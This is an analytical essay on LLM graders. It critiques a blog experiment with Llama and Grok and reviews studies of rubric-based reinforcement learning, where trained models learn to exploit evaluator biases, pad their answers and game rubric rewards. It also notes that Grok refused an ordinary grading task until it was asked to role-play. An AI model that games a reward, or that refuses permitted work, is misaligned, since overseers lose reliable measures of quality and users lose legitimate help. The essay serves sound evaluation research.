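In the quotation test, both submissions put the same four terms in quotation marks: "Romeo", "tip", "selling drugs" and "entrapment". The prompt allowed the answer "Roughly equal" if neither submission used quotations meaningfully. Llama chose A anyway and wrote that a quotation supported every answer, although only four of A's seven sections contain one. B has more quotations per paragraph, so no obvious way of counting favors A. Llama's error here is more serious than the miscount because it affected the verdict.

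The post instead complains that Llama mistook the name "Romeo" for a quotation. The court document also puts that name in quotation marks, so whether it counts as a quotation depends on a rule that normaldood didn't set.

In the outside-source test, A4 and B4 contain the same extra sentence and the same reference, so neither deserves a lower grade on that account. Llama chose A4 for the lower grade. Its explanation was contradictory, first claiming that the submission included something from outside the designated source and then that it had no external references. The post rightly says that Llama seems confused about the sources. But it also criticizes Llama for listing only faults, even though the prompt had asked which submission would get a lower grade.

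Llama may have favored whichever text came first. It chose the first submission both when asked for the better one and when asked for the worse one. A preference for the first text would explain all four answers, while the named proxies could explain at most two. Submission A's headings may also have made it stand out. The post doesn't mention swapping the order, which would have helped separate these explanations.

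### Prompts that assumed the answer

In the citation prompt, Llama had to choose which submission "would likely receive a higher grade mainly because" it had more citations. This wording presupposes that one of them would, and it calls for a prediction of someone else's grading. An evaluator that gave citations no weight in its own grading could still answer A. The test didn't measure Llama's own judgment of the content, so its choice isn't evidence that citations influenced that judgment.

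The system prompt, which contained Llama's standing instructions, also conflicted with the task. In the first four tests, it included an instruction not to compare the submissions, but the test prompt required Llama to choose between them. The system prompt also required Llama to identify factual errors and assess overall quality, which had little to do with counting citations or quotations. The post treats some of Llama's irrelevant remarks as criteria the model added itself, but the conflicting instructions may have caused them.

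Submission B differs from A in paragraphs and headings as well as citations, so the test can't separate their effects. Some of the citations missing from B weren't redundant. Its sentences about the evidence, the defense and the court's reasoning have lost their own references, so a grader could fairly give B a lower mark. Two of B's five remaining citations also leave out the name of the document, although the post says they are all well formatted.

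### The combined test had no weights

The fifth test's prompt doesn't mention any of the four proxies, although the post describes the test as a combination of them all. Llama didn't have the rubric either, so nothing had a stated weight. This makes the fifth test the closest in the experiment to a neutral condition.

It still produced many errors. Llama's output stated that the second submission lacked the reference to 2020, although both submissions contain it. It also stated that the court document mentions the charge on page 1, although Llama had not been given the document. The output ended with recommendations, although the system prompt prohibited advice. The post does not identify the false statement about 2020 or the forbidden advice as errors.

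These errors are, if anything, weak evidence against the idea that weighting proxies causes mistakes, because the fifth test used different texts and a different system prompt from the citation test. But the post says all five tests supported its hypothesis, including the layout test, which it elsewhere calls a successful control. The experiment can't test the hypothesis if any error counts as support and no result would count against it.

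The post also warns that Llama implied plagiarism purely because of the order of submissions. Llama first mentioned a "lack of originality" under the second submission, but then made the same criticism of both. The two texts share nearly every sentence, so many human graders would suspect copying too.

### Checking the answers against the court's summary

The submissions describe the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), a plain-language summary of one of its decisions. Police had a tip that someone called "Romeo" was selling drugs by phone. An officer rang the number, and "Romeo", who turned out to be Mr. Ahmad, agreed to sell him cocaine. Entrapment means tempting someone to commit a crime without good reason to suspect them. The court ruled that this wasn't entrapment, because police developed a reasonable suspicion during the call, before they asked to buy drugs. All four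 submissions state this correctly.

Comparing the other claims with the summary shows errors by the models and in the submissions:

| Claim | Source of the claim | Court's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Police had reasonable suspicion before the call | Grok | They developed it during the call |
| The case dates from 2011 | Grok | 2020 |
| Police got no drugs from Ahmad during the sting | Grok | He sold an officer cocaine |
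| The document states the charge | Llama | It names no precise charge |
| The document doesn't give the precise reasons for the lower court's decision | Submissions | It gives the trial judge's main reason |
| A tip led to two arrests | Submissions | Two separate tips, each followed by one arrest |

Grok called the submissions' account of the ruling a "serious error" and gave both a D or D–. A student could have received a very low grade partly for getting the central legal point right. This matters far more than miscounting a citation, and it seems unrelated to proxies, since Grok judged the two submissions almost equal despite their different layouts. The post correctly identifies Grok's mistake about the ruling but doesn't mention a simpler one. Grok claimed that B4 leaves out the sentence about two arrests, but both versions include it.

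The last two rows of the table show mistakes in the submissions, although the word "precise" leaves some room for argument about the lower court. Neither the models nor the post identified them as errors. Grok also complained that the document contains information the submissions say is missing, which the post dismisses as "simply incorrect". Grok's main example, the charge, was wrong, but the complaint was partly right. An answer key written before the tests would probably have revealed this.

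### What survives

The experiment supports the most modest of the three claims in the first section, that an evaluator makes errors when its instructions emphasize a proxy. Llama miscounted citations and wrongly credited one submission with more quotations. But this evidence covers only one old model and two versions of one text, and the annex shows only one answer per test.

The experiment can't show that weighting a proxy increases errors, because it has no proper neutral condition. The original hypothesis, that models "amplify, or at minimum, do not reduce" proxy-based grading errors, goes further. Testing either part of it requires a comparison with human graders, and nobody graded the submissions by hand.

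In the post, normaldood sensibly cautions that the findings apply only to the proxies and setting tested, and that future work should compare the models with people under similar constraints. The post also discloses that Grok refused the task until asked to role-play as an evaluator, and that nobody can confirm which temperature Grok used. But normaldood still concludes that all five tests supported the hypothesis, without accounting for the missing comparison with people.

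The post also assumes that showing Llama the rubric would have led it to add more criteria of its own, but acknowledges that it didn't test this. A study by the research organization RAND gives some reason to doubt the assumption. It compared several methods of automatic grading and found that using a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases this method was at least as accurate as nonexpert people. But RAND measured overall grading error, not how often models add their own criteria.

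### Redesigning the citation test

A useful first step would need only the two existing texts. Llama could count the citations in each text 20 times, with one text per request and no mention of grades, then repeat the task with an added statement that citations earn marks. If the counts were equally bad both times, the statement probably wouldn't be the cause. The test would take little time, but the results would apply only to counting in these two texts.

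Finding out whether citations interfere with judgments of content needs a larger experiment:

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Texts | 400 summaries of different court cases, half with the ruling misstated. Each has a version with 3 citations and one with 8, otherwise identical |
| Evaluator | One fixed model version, which gets the rubric, the court's own summary and one submission per request |
| Conditions | Citations worth 0%, 20% or 50% of the mark, with the same weights also tried on a control criterion |
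| Reference answers | A script counts citations under a stated rule. Two people check each ruling against the court's summary before grading starts |
| Runs | One for each version in each condition, plus a repeat of the neutral condition to measure random changes |
| Human arm | At least ten teaching assistants with the same materials and a time limit, who never see the same case twice |
| Result that would refute the hypothesis | The 90% interval for the rise in wrong verdicts on the ruling, from 0% to 50%, lies entirely below 5 points |

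With the court's summary, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on its memory of the case; relying on memory failed badly for Grok. The rubric stays in one piece because RAND found that splitting up the criteria did consistently worse than simpler approaches. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka recommends keeping the evaluated outputs so that others can check the comparison.

About 400 summaries would be enough if 16% of verdicts change at random, as in the earlier examples. If the weight made no difference, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of producing an interval entirely below 5 points. The equivalence test for the same limit needed 550 essays because it also had to rule out a large fall in errors. This experiment only has to rule out a large rise, because a fall would also refute the hypothesis.

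*Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian regression models for assessing automatic graders. Such a model could jointly estimate the effects of the weight, the number of citations and the misstated ruling.

The human arm would show roughly how people's errors change, but 400 summaries are too few to establish that the model's errors rise more than theirs. Even 400 is a lot for one person to prepare, so someone working alone could reasonably run only the counting test and claim only that Llama miscounts citations.

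## Deciding whether to replace the evaluator or rewrite the criteria

A repair aimed at the wrong cause of error may change very little. The results of the experiment narrow down the choice:

| Result | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator miscounts citations, but its content verdicts are right | It counts badly | Count by script |
| Content errors are equally common whether or not citations carry weight | It judges content badly under any weights | Add worked examples or change the model |
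| Content errors rise with the weight on citations, and rise more than people's | The weight interferes with this evaluator's judgment | Grade content in a separate request or change the model |
| Content errors rise about equally in the model and in people | The criteria are hard for anyone to apply | Simplify the criteria, or grade content and citations separately |
| The content mark rises with the number of citations even when they earn nothing | The evaluator reacts to citations in the text | Remove the references before it grades content |
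| Marks follow the criteria but are far from the intended scores | The criteria reward the wrong things | Rewrite the criteria |

Several rows can apply at once, and the data may not be enough to tell them apart. In the 200-essay example, the lecturer couldn't tell whether weighting citations raised the model's errors more than the teaching assistants'. Grading content separately makes sense either way, but a new model would probably help only if the old one was the problem.

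Counting with a script is the easiest repair, and it applies to more than citations. *Autorubric* had Gemini-3-Flash judge the length of answers in 100 artificial conversations. The model caught 70% of the answers labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long. A script can count the words, but someone still has to decide the word limit.

### The most each repair could gain

The lecturer can estimate the benefit of a repair before trying it. In the example with four versions of the Mill essay, the evaluator's total marks were 61, 77, 50 and 71, while the essays deserved 70, 70, 55 and 55. These are the average errors, ignoring their direction:

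| Repair | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.25 |
| A perfect evaluator with the same rubric | 7.5 |
| The same evaluator, with content worth 100% | 2.8 |
| A perfect evaluator, with content worth 100% | 0 |

The third row assumes that the evaluator's content marks stay the same. If the evaluator stops being lenient toward the flawed essay once citations earn nothing, the error will be even smaller. So the lecturer should rewrite the rubric first, even though the evaluator also made a serious mistake.

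This conclusion depends on the intended scores, which a colleague who wants students to practise citing would set differently.

### Two evaluators, four training runs

The experiment described in the first section separated the two kinds of error. In it, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one copy learned from GPT-4o-mini's marks and the other from GPT-OSS-120B's, with all other training settings the same.

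To choose the evaluators, the researchers compared several candidates with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The candidates and the panel graded the untrained model's answers with the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from how each grader applied the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected:

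$$\text{wrong-credit rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,n_k\,z_k}{\sum_k w_k\,n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is 1 if the evaluator credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and $z_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
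| Wrong-credit rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Wrong-credit rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The rise in the wrong-credit rate doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator was making more new mistakes. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong early in training. If the model later runs out of real improvements and earns only 21 correct new credits, another 39 wrong ones would make up 65% of that later batch.

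The panel's scores are clearer evidence that training went wrong. In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

HealthBench, whose medical rubrics come from physicians, showed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. (The paper says it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%.) The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Replacing the evaluator therefore helped, at least as measured by rubrics.

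### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The examples here apply them to the Mill essay:

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for Mill's rule and an exception, but the essay gives only the rule |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The essay never explains why Mill would protect offensive opinions, but the evaluator infers the reason |
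| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks about harm to others, but the essay discusses free speech in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both models. A better evaluator may therefore make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

The most common mistake, 32.9% of the total, was to mark a criterion with two requirements as met when the answer satisfied only one. This is an application error, but the easiest fix may be to split the criterion in two. This study didn't test that, so the lecturer would have to try it.

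The shares are also less certain than they look, because GPT-5.4 wrote the explanation of each mistake under instructions that presupposed the evaluator had failed. If the panel had wrongly rejected a credit, GPT-5.4 would still have had to explain why the evaluator was wrong.

### What the better evaluator left unrepaired

To look for faults in the rubrics, the three panel models compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, 432 of the 500 comparisons had a clear winner both times:

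| | Untrained model wins without the rubric | Trained model wins without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model wins with the rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained model wins with the rubric | 304 | 69 |

The trained model won 86% of these comparisons when the judges used the rubric and 18% when they didn't. The same models judged both times, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to a weak evaluator.

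The rubrics suggest a cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met far more of the criteria for safety warnings (60%, up from 26%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding faults.

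The obvious repair would be to give accuracy more weight or penalize padding. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest such changes but did not test them. They also note that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the longer answers.

The choice of evaluator still mattered a great deal. In medicine, overall quality, rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. GPT-OSS-120B, the better evaluator, prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Even in the best run, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

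### Are the references any better?

The panel may have been wrong in some of its disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the evaluators with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to passes and fails:

| Evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
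| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the 15–21% of its new medical credits that the panel rejected may include many reasonable verdicts. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it matched both the panel and the experts less well.

Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The members may share habits that experts don't have, although the experts' own inconsistency could also explain some of the difference. The expert verdicts covered answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so they don't show how well the panel grades a model that has learned to satisfy an evaluator.

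The comparison without the rubric has a different problem. The judges didn't see the criteria for each question, but their general instructions amounted to another rubric. The judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer.

The judges also rated accuracy by the number of false claims, giving the lowest rating for five or more. A longer answer could therefore get a lower rating even if the same share of its claims were false. As the trained model met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not tend to rise. A patient might still be worse off with the longer answer, but the instruction to count false claims largely determined that the judges would rate it lower.

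The result was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions. Without the rubric, judges preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner, compared with 82% on the original questions. The paper links the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But that balance can't explain why these judges chose the untrained model less often, because they didn't see the rubrics and the model hadn't trained on them. A better explanation may be that the answers to HealthBench's questions had grown by a factor of only 1.7.

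It's plausible that the rubrics are faulty, but uncertain how faulty they are, because the experts checked verdicts on single criteria and didn't choose between whole answers. A good next test would be to have physicians compare a sample of answers blind, without instructions about length. The lecturer can do the same by asking two colleagues which of two essays is better without showing them the rubric.

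### A better model or a different grading method

The RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of improving an evaluator. It compared marks given by five models, all now old, with experts' marks on school essays, biology answers, records of an AI system ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests.

Their main result, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, came from changing the model. It compares GPT-4.1 and other models with an older or smaller grading model, all using essentially the same single rubric, so it is not evidence for using a single rubric.

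The evidence about grading methods comes from comparisons within each model. The table shows some of them, with the average distance from the expert mark as a percentage of the scale:

| Texts and model | Single rubric | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% (new subcriteria) |
| School essays, GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% (new subcriteria) |
| School essays, GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% (new subcriteria) |
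| Biology answers, GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% (one item per request) |
| Biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% (one item per request) |

For the first alternative, a model divided the original rubric into new subcriteria, and software chose their weights. The single rubric did better in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. But the alternative method can introduce faults into the criteria, so its worse results are only weak evidence about grading the existing criteria one at a time.

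Grading one item per request is closer to the lecturer's plan. It helped the three smaller models grade the biology answers, but all five models did better with the single rubric on the DNA task. Separate grading is therefore worth trying when the lecturer has evidence of spillover, but not as a default.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants graded 48 biology answers. The people's average error was 13.2% on the essays, compared with 9.5% for GPT-4.1, and 18.7% on biology, compared with 13.4%. Adjusting for individual graders reduced the differences to 3 points on the essays and 1.5 points on biology, and only the essay difference was statistically significant. This adjustment is hard to interpret because no grader was both a person and a model. With only three people in each group,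 the results could also depend heavily on who took part.

Since the experts used the same rubrics, the study can't show whether a rubric rewards the right things.

Worked examples are another easy repair. *Autorubric* tested them with Gemini-3-Flash, which gave 819 verdicts on chemistry answers. Five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 others wrong. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers to the same questions reached 86.8%. If the lecturer sets the same questions every year and has enough marked answers, a small specialized model might be better than a large general one.

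Retraining on matched pairs, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, can reduce a bias without clearly making the evaluator better.

### Leaving out criteria during training

Developers who use rubric scores as a reward can also make the rubric harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly left out some criteria at each training step, so that no trick for satisfying one criterion would always pay. If $m_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ stays in and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

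$$\tilde{J} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,v_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

As before, $w_k$ is the weight and $v_k$ is the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator grades all 16 answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to grade answers to new questions with different rubrics. These are Claude's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

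| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria, best score | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| All criteria, average late in training | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30% left out, average late in training | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50% left out, average late in training | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Leaving out half of the criteria also reduced the share that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science, but most of the problem remained. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a lower score than leaving out none, as did giving more weight to the criteria on which the answers differed most.

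The table also suggests a simpler repair, stopping training sooner. The ordinary training run scored higher at its peak than either alternative did later on, especially in science. A peak score is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to tell, without an outside evaluator, when training has peaked and should stop. They show the model the rubric, have it answer, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answer without the rubric. When this gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But this method can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

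The evidence for leaving out criteria is weaker in medicine than in science. Yang and colleagues report a gain of up to 3 points in medicine, from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 with half of the criteria left out and 23.2 with all of them. When they repeated the run with half left out, the model scored only 23.1. The largest model's gains in science, 6 to 7 points, are bigger than this difference between repeated runs, but the researchers did not repeat the science runs.

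### Planting a known bias

It is easier to test a diagnosis when someone knows the right answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed for this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on marks from an evaluator and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

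Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The features were particular words, kind wishes, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each one on medical questions and a set of instruction-following tasks.

The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. Models produced both these scores and the "clean" marks, so the testbed has no certain measure of quality, even though its bias is known.

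The model learned to exploit some biases much sooner than others. By step 116, it had adopted the three features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. It took until step 301 or later to adopt the three that were more common in bad answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that training on quality also reinforces features that good answers tend to have. If the same is true of students, a proxy that is initially a good sign of quality, as citations may be, could be one of the first they exploit.

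Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training records for the point where exploitation begins. It found exploitation in all six runs, usually close to the right step. Two simpler monitors missed it in three of the six. But every run contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also doesn't propose a repair.

The lecturer can borrow the idea with very little work. A colleague secretly adds 5 points to the evaluator's content mark for some of the essays with 8 citations, and the lecturer then runs the usual analysis. If the analysis doesn't detect the added points, the lecturer can't use it to rule out a real bias of that size.

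### Retesting on fresh texts

If the lecturer changes the prompt and regrades only the 24 essays that the model got wrong in the neutral condition, the errors would fall to 16 even if the new prompt had no effect. In the earlier example, 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) changed between identical runs. If the overall error rate stays the same, 8 of those 16 change from wrong to right.

Regrading all 200 essays solves this problem but creates another if the lecturer tries many repairs, because the prompt with the best result will tend to look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts each have a true error rate of 18%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will appear to have an error rate of about 14% on 200 essays. In practice the prompts will share many mistakes, which makes this gap smaller but usually doesn't remove it.

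In the RAND study, Dev and colleagues used software to tune the prompts on artificial graded answers, then tested them on real ones. GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests rose from 9.8% to 46.9%, and GPT-4o's on school essays rose from 11.9% to 33.3%. They suspect that the prompts fitted peculiarities of the artificial answers. Without a test on other texts, the tuned prompts might have seemed better.

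The lecturer should therefore set some essays aside at the start and use them only to test the chosen repair. As before, detecting a change of 6 points takes about 350 essays. The retest should include both sound and flawed versions, because a stricter prompt might catch more of the flawed essays but also fail more of the sound ones.

If the lecturer rewrites the criteria, even unused essays from the same year aren't enough to test them, because students wrote those essays for the old rubric. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria before the model it was grading had been trained. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, it wrongly credited 41.5% after a model had been trained on its marks in the ordinary way for 600 steps. The models and questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an evaluator can look much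 better on texts whose writers haven't yet adapted to it. Students adapt too, so the lecturer should repeat the test on the first essays written under the new rubric.
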